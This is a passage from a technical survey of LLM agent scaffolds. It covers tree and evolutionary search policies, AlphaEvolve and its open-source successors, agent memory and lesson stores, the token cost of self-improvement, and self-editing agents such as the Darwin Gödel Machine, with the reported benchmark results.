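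Toledo and colleagues rescale scores so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1. In the example, this gives branch A a mean of 0.81 and branch B a mean of 0. With any of the values of c they compared (0, 0.25 and 0.75), the search would stay in branch A for now, so a tree search can behave much like a greedy one.

### Populations and archives

An evolutionary policy keeps a population of programs and draws the next parent at random, with better odds for better programs. AIRA2 ranks its N programs from 1 (best) to N and draws the one with rank r with a probability proportional to

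(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors the top-ranked programs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set it to 0.2, which gives the six scored programs in the example weights of 6⁵, 5⁵ and so on down to 1. The scaffold would choose A1 64 percent of the time, A3 26 percent and A4 8 percent, but B only about once in 12,000 draws. With T = 1, B's chance would be 5 percent.

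Using ranks makes the odds independent of the scale of the scores. If the chance were proportional to the raw score, A1 would get 18 percent and B 14 percent, which barely favors the better program. In a population of 100 with T = 0.2, the best program gets 6 percent of the draws and the top ten get 47 percent, so the same setting favors the best programs less as the population grows during the search.

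A population can still fill up with close relatives of one successful program. MAP-Elites, an older evolutionary method, prevents this. It sorts programs into cells by features other than the score, such as length or complexity, and keeps the best program in each cell. If the cells were types of model, A1 and B would both survive, because B is the best neural network so far. Island models instead split the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

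### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind agent whose program database draws on both MAP-Elites and islands. Its predecessor was FunSearch, a 2023 system in which a language model evolved a single function to find new mathematical objects or rules of thumb for algorithms. The two differ greatly in scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
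| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators in parallel |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, results, instructions and background material |

To start AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a complete program, marks the blocks that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The program can be very crude, such as a set of functions that each return a constant. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following cycle:

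1. The scaffold draws a parent program from the database, along with other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the instructions and any equations or papers the user has added. It can vary the wording at random, and it can include advice written by the model itself, which evolves in a separate database.
3. A Gemini model returns find-and-replace edits. In 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a large number of candidates, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.
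4. The evaluator runs the new program on small tests first. Only programs that do well go on to larger and harder tests.
5. If the results are promising, the program and its scores go into the database.

Testing in stages can save a lot of computing time. Suppose the small test takes 6 minutes, the full one takes 10 hours, and one program in ten passes the small test. Testing 100 programs then takes 110 hours instead of 1,000. The risk is that the small test rejects a program that would have done well on the full test.

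AlphaEvolve can also optimize for several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves the one score the user cares about. They suggest this happens because programs that excel on different scores tend to have different structures, so the model sees more varied examples in its prompt.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for formulas by gradient descent, which makes many small numerical adjustments to reduce an error. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in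 each formula to whole or half numbers to make sure the formula was exact.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either work only in arithmetic with two elements or cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. It reached these results through 15 successive mutations, which changed the optimizer, the loss function and the starting values.

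Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs made large gains from simple starting points, while later ones specialized in fine adjustments.

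Later work has applied AlphaEvolve to other problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new constructions and cites a separate project that used AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems, including a version of the traveling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips. In 2026 Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google Cloud customers.

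Setting up a search can still take a lot of human work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How many evaluations the successors need

Several groups have built open-source systems with the same design, and some aim to need far fewer evaluations. After only about 150 programs, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a circle-packing problem, where the goal is to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* credits this efficiency to rejecting near-duplicates, a balanced choice of parents, and a bandit rule that decides which of several language models writes the next edit. The rule favors the models whose edits have helped most but still sometimes uses the others.

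The two figures do not give an exact ratio, because AlphaEvolve's "thousands" describes its typical use, not its count for circle packing. Comparing systems on equal budgets is more informative. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the open-source system of that name beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

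A short search can also produce very little improvement. *AgentServeSim* (2026) ran OpenEvolve for 50 iterations on each of several rules for serving AI agents' requests. One evolved rule cut mean completion time by 0.5 percent compared with the hand-written rule it started from.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analyzed 121 runs of four open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with 100 iterations per run. They traced each run's best program back through its parents to the starting program and found a median of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. In a typical run, therefore, more than nine in ten iterations produced programs that were not direct ancestors of the best one. Some of those programs may still have helped, because the model can learn from them when they appear in a prompt.

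About 30 percent of the lines of code added during the searches were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted earlier. Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score.

Higher scores on the public tests did not always mean higher scores on the private ones. On one programming problem, the changes that improved OpenEvolve's public score also raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while those that improved ShinkaEvolve's lowered its private rating by 1,610. Ranking search systems by public score could therefore put the wrong one first.

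### Search policies against operators

When one agent beats another, the reason could be its search policy, its operators or the machine it runs on. Toledo and colleagues separated these factors in 2025 by combining different policies and operators in AIRA-dojo. They tested the combinations on 22 MLE-bench tasks, giving each attempt 24 hours on one GPU.

Researchers first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with MCTS or an evolutionary search. Neither helped noticeably, and changing the exploration constant in MCTS made little difference. They then wrote new operators that prompt the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones after a program has several children. When the model improves a program, the prompt includes what the scaffold has already tried from that same program. When it repairs a program, the prompt includes all the earlier repairs in the chain, so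 that the model does not undo one of them.

With DeepSeek R1 as the model, the medal rates were:

| Operators | Search policy | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | greedy | 39.8% |
| New | greedy | 45.5% |
| New | MCTS | about 47% |

The new operators added 5.7 percentage points, and MCTS added about 1.5 more. The greedy policy was slightly ahead of MCTS on gold medals alone. The operators may already do some of what the policy would otherwise do, since a model that sees earlier attempts from the same program can avoid repeating them. The computing environment had a larger effect than either. AIDE's medal rate with another model, o1-preview, rose from a published 35.2 percent to 45.9 percent when it ran in AIRA-dojo.

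Hambardzumyan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, partly revised this picture in 2026. They caution that unreliable validation scores may have hidden the benefit of better search. After fixing the evaluation in AIRA2, they compared its evolutionary search with eight workers that started every attempt from scratch. Without evolution, AIRA2 ranked about 8 percentile points lower after 24 hours and 11 points lower after 72, when it reached the 65.2nd percentile. A single GPU with evolution reached the 63.5th percentile after 72 hours, almost as high as the eight GPUs without it.

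This is strong evidence for building on earlier results, but it doesn't show that a population beats a greedy policy, because the greedy policy builds on earlier results too. Foster and colleagues at Meta still used the simpler greedy policy when they ran AIRA-dojo in their 2026 experiments on ranking plans.

Zou and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving six agents the same model, code editor and budget of 100 runs per task. The best agent, a four-stage tree search called The AI Scientist v2, achieved a mean improvement of 0.193. Autoresearch, with its keep-or-revert rule, achieved 0.192, AIDE 0.178 and OpenEvolve 0.151. Toledo and colleagues' MCTS agent tied for last with 0.132, although MCTS had come out ahead in their own study. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor and supporting tools to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt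 the more elaborate agents most.

### When a richer policy pays

The averages don't show how much the results vary by task. On a privacy task, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.482. On a task in self-supervised learning, which trains models without labels, Autoresearch scored 0.003, compared with 0.113 for The AI Scientist v2.

Zou and colleagues attribute this pattern to how often small changes help. When many edits raise the score, the greedy rule accumulates gains without spending runs on weaker branches. When few do, it can get stuck because it discards any program that does not immediately improve the score, even one that could lead to a much better design. Across the 18 tasks, Autoresearch ranked first on those where changes often helped and sixth on the others. The researchers divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than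 a prediction made in advance.

Misleading scores are another reason to keep several branches. If A1's 0.78 came from a lucky run, a greedy agent will keep building on it, while an agent that keeps a population will also develop A3 and A4. Toledo and colleagues measured how much each policy gained when it searched with the hidden test scores instead of the validation scores. The medal rate rose by 15 to 17 percentage points for the greedy agents, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent and 9.4 for MCTS, so the greedy agents had lost the most to misleading scores. Another remedy is to improve the evaluation, as AIRA2 did.

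Exploration is easiest to justify when each run takes little compute. An agent limited to ten runs may never make up for the runs it used to test three weak branches. Many machines also help, because they can develop different branches at the same time. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared one worker with eight workers sharing a population, using the same total GPU time, the eight did slightly worse at first but were 7.5 percentile points ahead after 144 GPU-hours.

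Even when runs are expensive, it can help to take the choice of direction away from the model. Prakriya, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Arbor*, tested this at the chipmaker AMD, where agents tried to speed up the software that serves a large language model. One benchmark run took up to an hour. All versions used the same model, tools and record of earlier results, and each kept a successful change as the new baseline. They differed in who or what chose the part of the system to work on next:

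| How the next target was chosen | Increase in performance |
|---|---|
| The agent chose for itself | 14% |
| One category at a time, in a fixed order | 26.4% |
| A bandit rule based on UCB1 | 30.1% |
| Several agents on different targets in parallel | 33.4% |

When the agent chose the next plan itself, it tended to pursue quick gains and drop a difficult target after one failure. The parallel version outperformed the bandit rule but used several times as many tokens as the other versions.

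Arbor's bandit rule gives each category of changes the value

v · r + C √(ln N / n)

where v is the estimated room for improvement, r is the share of attempts that succeeded, N is the number of iterations so far and n is the number of attempts in the category. An untried category starts with r = 0.5. In one run, the agent had estimated the room for improvement at 30 percent for one category and 10 percent for another. Leaving out the exploration bonus, the first falls behind once fewer than one in six attempts succeed, because 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.10 × 0.5. After several failures the rule did switch, and the agent then found a change worth 19.4 percent in the second category.

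Prakriya and colleagues replayed this run with values of C from 0 to 2.82, and the rule picked the winning category at the same step every time. The exploration bonus made no difference, and the benefit came from lowering the value of a direction that kept failing. A policy may therefore need only a reliable way to detect that its current direction has stopped working.

Zou and colleagues' adaptive agent follows a greedy rule until progress stalls, then starts new branches from the best programs found so far and develops them in turn. It ranked first or second both on tasks where small changes often helped and on tasks where they rarely did.

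## What the agent keeps from finished runs, and what keeping it costs

A search policy reuses results within one task. When the agent moves on to another task, it can rarely use its old programs directly, but what it learned while writing them might help. The model's weights do not change between tasks, so these lessons have to be supplied as text in the prompt or as files the model can open. Researchers call this stored material the agent's memory.

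Suppose an agent has finished the bicycle-hire task and must now predict taxi trips. The scaffold could pass on its experience in several forms:

| Form | What the scaffold stores | When the model sees it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every action and result | In every prompt | The prompt grows until it is too long or too expensive |
| Retrieved examples | Complete earlier attempts | When the current situation resembles an old one | A successful attempt also contained bad steps |
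| Retrieved lessons | Short pieces of advice | At the start of a similar task | The advice is wrong or too general |
| Summary | One document that the model keeps revising | In every prompt | A revision deletes useful detail |
| Bounded note | A summary with a maximum length | In every prompt | New lessons push out old ones |
| Skill | A reusable program or procedure | When the model decides to use it | The surroundings have changed and the steps no longer work |

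### Reusing successful attempts

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tests an agent that retrieves examples of past attempts. The agent starts with a database of 4 to 18 attempts written by people. As it works through a set of training tasks, it adds each of its own successes, including the plan, the reasoning and the actions. It leaves out failures because it is hard to tell which steps of a failed attempt were bad. At every step of a new task, the scaffold retrieves the 6 or 10 examples most similar to the current situation and puts them in the prompt.

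They ran the agent with GPT-4o-mini on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and a game of combining elements (Wordcraft). The table gives success rates on new tasks:

| Database | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All of the agent's successes added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Selection among whole databases | 91% | 78% | 64% |
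| Selection among single examples | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On ALFWorld, adding every successful run to the database helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which reached 88 percent with the human examples. Most of the gain came in the first 100 training tasks, which brought the agent to 84 percent. The next 3,400 added only 5 points. As the database grows, the agent retrieves each new example less often.

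Selection helps because some successes are bad examples. An agent can finish a task despite a mistake, and a later agent may copy the mistake. To select among databases, Sarukkai and colleagues grew five in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. To select among single examples, they scored each example τ by what happened when the agent used it:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

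Here oᵢ is 1 if task *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during that task. An example retrieved six times in a successful task and twice in a failed one scores 6/8, or 0.75. Such scores need a lot of data. With only 100 training tasks, the agent reached 81 percent on ALFWorld with both kinds of selection and 84 percent with neither.

Sarukkai and colleagues estimate in a NeurIPS 2025 poster that replacing GPT-4o with the smaller model and this database would save more than $500,000 over a million ALFWorld tasks.

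### Storing lessons and skills

Records of complete attempts are long and full of details that matter only once. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons instead. After each task, a judge decides whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes several lessons, drawing strategies to repeat from a success or mistakes to avoid from a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The scaffold adds the lessons to a bank. When a new task begins, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks and puts them in the model's instructions.

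On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On software repairs, the same model's success rate rose from 34.2 to 38.8 percent. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 percent. The judge was right about only 72.7 percent of the shopping attempts, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent gave similar results.

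These comparisons leave out what else the agent could have done with the tokens. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, gave a plain agent 15 steps per task and three agents with memory 10 steps each. They also removed duplicate text from the web pages that the plain agent read. On four WebArena sites, the success rates and the tokens per task were:

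| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, 15 steps | 44.8% (73,600) | 32.7% (90,200) | 42.1% (95,500) |
| Workflows stored as text | 39.3% (99,300) | 27.0% (88,500) | 38.0% (115,000) |
| Skills stored as code | 41.0% (107,300) | 29.0% (99,800) | 40.2% (125,800) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82,600) | 24.6% (81,000) | 37.0% (101,900) |

The extra steps explain only part of the difference. With Gemini 3 Flash and untrimmed pages, the plain agent solved about 41.4 percent of tasks in 10 steps, still more than ReasoningBank. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that such memories supply. They also note that WebArena tasks are largely self-contained, so a benchmark whose later tasks depend on earlier ones could favor memory. On a set of office tasks, ReasoningBank and the plain agent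 tied at 55.6 percent.

Memory uses tokens when the model writes it and again each time it appears in a prompt. A 500-token lesson included in the prompt at every step of a ten-step task adds 5,000 tokens, not counting those used to write it.

Skills stored as code can also fail when a page changes partway through. A typical skill is a Python function that clicks a series of buttons, identifying each by a number the browser software assigned. If the first click reloads the page, the remaining numbers may belong to other buttons or to none. A plain agent avoids this problem because it looks at the page before every action.

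### Notes that lose detail

A summary takes less space than a collection of attempts, but a model that rewrites the whole summary at each update can delete most of it in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the summary had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the summary to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no summary.

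Their method, ACE, prevents this by storing a "playbook" of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. The model proposes new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook, so updating one item leaves the others intact. Another step removes near-duplicates.

A long note can still fail to change what the agent does. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that kept running out of legal moves. Its notes correctly described the problem and included advice to check the corners of the board, but the problem recurred because the notes did not identify the earlier moves that led to it. General principles and repeated observations can also crowd out the one lesson that matters.

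### Lessons that are wrong

A wrong lesson can do more damage than a missing one because the agent applies it repeatedly. *Hippo* (2026) describes a case where an agent had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and the resulting lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved the lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

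The developers then hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one fixed the problem.

Bad luck can also produce a wrong lesson. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools, one of which had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. The better tool had failed by chance in the previous run, and the model had written a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record, the failure and the lesson. It chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, so the failure had little effect without the lesson.

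The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake. Six of the models showed a substantial effect, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or none. The rate fell to 3.1 percent when the lesson writer was allowed to conclude that nothing needed to change and the instructions were the same after successes and failures. The experiment used invented tools and a single lesson, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

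Deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough to get rid of it. Suppose an agent has stored the rule that logarithms always help. It uses logarithms in every later task, so every later success includes them, and a model that draws new lessons from those successes may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared different kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three models:

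| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Records of attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from the records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

In the last version, the scaffold retrieves similar records before each task. It either shows them to the model directly or has the model turn them into patterns to imitate, a strategy, or warnings. A bandit rule picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, and the scaffold discards the guidance after use. When Wang and colleagues stored the guidance instead, the success rate fell in all four settings, from 54.7 to 26.7 percent in the worst case and from 96.0 to 92.7 percent in the mildest. This is good evidence against keeping every rule. The evidence that errors in earlier rules lead to errors in later ones is weaker, because it shows only statistical associations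 between them.

### Training a model to write better notes

None of these methods trains the model on whether its notes help. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds that training, using ACE's playbook as the notes. A single model acts, reflects on the attempt and edits the playbook for the next one. The model's weights change during training and stay fixed during testing. The playbook passes only between attempts at the same task, so it does not carry lessons to new tasks.

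During training, the scaffold tests each edit by running a fresh attempt with the edited playbook. If P is the old playbook and u the edit, the reward is

r(u) = R(new attempt with P′), where P′ = Apply(P, u)

and R is the task's score. A reflection receives the average reward of the edits based on it. Training then strengthens edits that did better than other edits of the same reflection, and reflections that did better than others on the same attempt. A good reflection can therefore earn a high reward even if it describes a failed attempt.

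The table shows the average of the best score in three attempts. The first two columns of results come from the same model, which learned only to act.

| Benchmark | Acting only, no notes | Acting only, with notes | Trained to act and write notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind (code-breaking) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| AppWorld | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
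| MiniSWEBench (software repair) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

On MBPP and AppWorld, the model without training in note-writing did slightly worse with its own notes than with three independent attempts. To measure how much the trained model's notes contributed, Kim and colleagues repeated the test but discarded every edit to them. On MiniSWEBench the score fell by 0.09, its whole advantage over the model trained only to act. On MBPP it fell by 0.01, so there the training had mainly improved the model's programming. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and each method was trained only once.

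### The RSI tax

Improving an agent can cost more than using it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, count the tokens spent on both:

total tokens = task tokens + update tokens

tax rate = update tokens / task tokens

The update tokens are called the "RSI tax", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. They include tokens used on updates that the agent tests and then rejects. Tokens used to read a stored note during a task count as task tokens.

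The study used two streams of tasks. One had 105 positions in software repositories, 15 in a row from each of seven projects, and the agent lost its memory between projects. The other had 89 separate command-line tasks, with memory kept throughout. Every task counted only at its first attempt, before the agent could learn from it. Zhang, Li and Wang compared six methods:

- Static keeps nothing.
- ReasoningBank stores lessons.
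- EvoSkill searches for reusable skills.
- Meta-Harness searches for better scaffold code.
- RRSI also edits the scaffold, but discourages changes that suit only the benchmark.
- Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN) keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens.

After every four tasks, SRN gives the model its current note and excerpts from recent failures, and the model writes a replacement note. SRN never tests whether the new note is better, but the prompt tells the model to remove unsupported claims, separate facts from hypotheses, and avoid inferring a specific cause from a failing score.

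The table shows accuracy, with total tokens in millions in brackets:

| Method | Repositories, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Repositories, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8% (488) | 38.1% (180) | 69.7% (186) | 66.3% (79) |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0% (521) | 37.1% (191) | 69.7% (199) | 67.4% (85) |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7% (977) | 40.0% (496) | 77.5% (763) | 65.2% (318) |
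| EvoSkill | 41.0% (1,167) | 40.0% (612) | 71.9% (899) | 68.5% (359) |
| RRSI | 44.8% (1,093) | 39.0% (574) | 74.2% (606) | 61.8% (454) |
| SRN | 48.6% (493) | 41.0% (157) | 78.7% (215) | 68.5% (87) |

SRN matched or beat the accuracy of the three search-based methods in every setting. On average, it used 65.6 percent fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2 percent fewer than RRSI and 71.0 percent fewer than EvoSkill. Its accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than Static's, and it used 3.6 percent more tokens. With GPT-6 Luna on the repositories, it used fewer tokens than Static because the tasks themselves took less work.

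The terminal stream with DeepSeek shows why the accounting matters:

| Millions of tokens | Meta-Harness | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 184.13 | 214.37 |
| Updates | 578.45 | 0.28 |
| Total | 762.57 | 214.65 |
| Tax rate | 314% | 0.13% |

Meta-Harness used fewer tokens than SRN on the tasks themselves, but 3.6 times as many when updates are included. It solved 69 tasks, and SRN solved 70.

Most of the tax went on verification, which means rerunning the agent on completed tasks to compare versions. Verification made up 74.8 percent of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent for EvoSkill and 93.6 percent for RRSI. Much of the spending also went toward skills, lessons or code that no later task used, ranging from 23.7 percent for RRSI to 63.6 percent for ReasoningBank.

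Some of the tests could not have led to an improvement. In one update, Meta-Harness used about 604,000 tokens to test new code against a version that had already scored 100 percent, even though the new code would have been accepted only if it scored higher. In another, EvoSkill used 58 million tokens to re-evaluate three old versions and run two extra attempts. Both attempts succeeded, so EvoSkill had no failure to learn from and proposed nothing.

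Part of this token use comes from how Zhang, Li and Wang adapted the methods to a stream. The original EvoSkill tests on a fixed set of tasks, while their version retests its old skills whenever the set changes. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, this retesting used 497 million of the 716 million update tokens. Without it, updates would still have used 219 million tokens, more than the 182 million EvoSkill used on the tasks.

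SRN's accuracy is less certain than its low cost. It never led the best search-based method by more than three tasks, and the study used only one order of the terminal tasks. The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that stored guidance is harmful. SRN's cautious prompt and frequent revisions may explain the difference, but neither study tested the other's method.

The streams are also too short to show whether an improvement that uses many tokens eventually saves more than it used. Each repository project allowed only three updates, and only three tasks remained after the last one. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than SRN. If it stopped updating at the end of the stream and kept that saving, it would make up the difference of 548 million tokens after about 1,600 more tasks. A company that runs an agent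 for years could easily pass that number, provided the tasks and the model stay similar enough for the improvement to keep working.

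## Loops that rewrite the agent's own code

Two of the methods in that comparison, Meta-Harness and RRSI, change the agent's scaffold code instead of its notes. A scaffold is an ordinary program, so an agent that can improve a bicycle-hire forecast can also try to improve a scaffold, including its own. The loop stays the same, but each part moves up a level:

| Part of the loop | Inner loop | Outer loop |
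|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A program for one task | A complete agent |
| Run | Execute the program | Have the agent work on a set of tasks |
| Score | The program's result | The agent's average result |
| Next plan | An edit to the program | An edit to the agent's code |

The weights of the language model stay fixed in every system in this section. Only the scaffold changes.

Each score in the outer loop takes a lot of computation. Testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 attempts, and one attempt can itself be a search that lasts for hours. But a better coding agent might write better edits to its own code, whereas a better bicycle forecast doesn't help with the next edit.

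### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the system that made this idea practical. It starts with a simple coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The scaffold draws a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's odds rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but never reach zero.
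2. The model reads the parent's test logs and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In 80 iterations over about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace single passages. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

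These changes also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's rate.

Two further experiments tested what the design contributes. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at editing agents than the original was. When the scaffold kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad change held back all later versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a keep-or-revert rule would have discarded them.

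### Choosing ancestors by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a high score is a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that it holds only weakly. Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate of how promising an agent is as a parent is

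successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent P solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its three children solved only 8 of 20 each. P's clade, meaning P and its descendants, has 36 successes in 80 attempts, or 45 percent. Agent Q solved 10 of 20, but its two children solved 13 and 14, so its clade has 37 successes in 60 attempts, or 62 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor P for its own score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor Q for its clade's score.

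It doesn't always choose the clade with the highest rate. For each agent, the scaffold draws a random number from

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

where S and F are the clade's successes and failures, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. This method, called Thompson sampling, serves the same purpose as UCB1. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets another chance. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which narrows the distributions and reduces exploration.

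The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from the creation of agents. It runs one test at a time instead of giving each new agent a whole batch of tasks, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. After N tests, it creates a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents. It has about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well it predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the results most closely tied to that score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate and 0.29 for the measure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses. It was 0.44 for SICA, another self-editing agent, in which the best agent so far writes the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights,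 the clade estimate's advantage is much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, the clade estimate was clearly better with or without the weights.

The final agents differed less than the correlations suggest. With 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. Both methods started from an agent that solved 24. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that one method finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine more clearly saved computing time, using 517 CPU-hours compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231.

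A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark, and raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the rate rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model reached 39.6 percent on those tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in this setting. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs take no resources and every self-modification takes the same amount. The practical system is much weaker because it has only an estimate of that potential. The estimate is also an average over existing descendants, whereas the theorem concerns the best agent that the clade can be expected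 to produce.

### Editing the routine that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent edits its own code, but people wrote the routine that suggests what to change, and no agent can alter it. The system also depends on benchmark tasks that use the same skills as self-improvement. Practice at repairing code helps an agent edit its own code, whereas practice at writing poetry might not.

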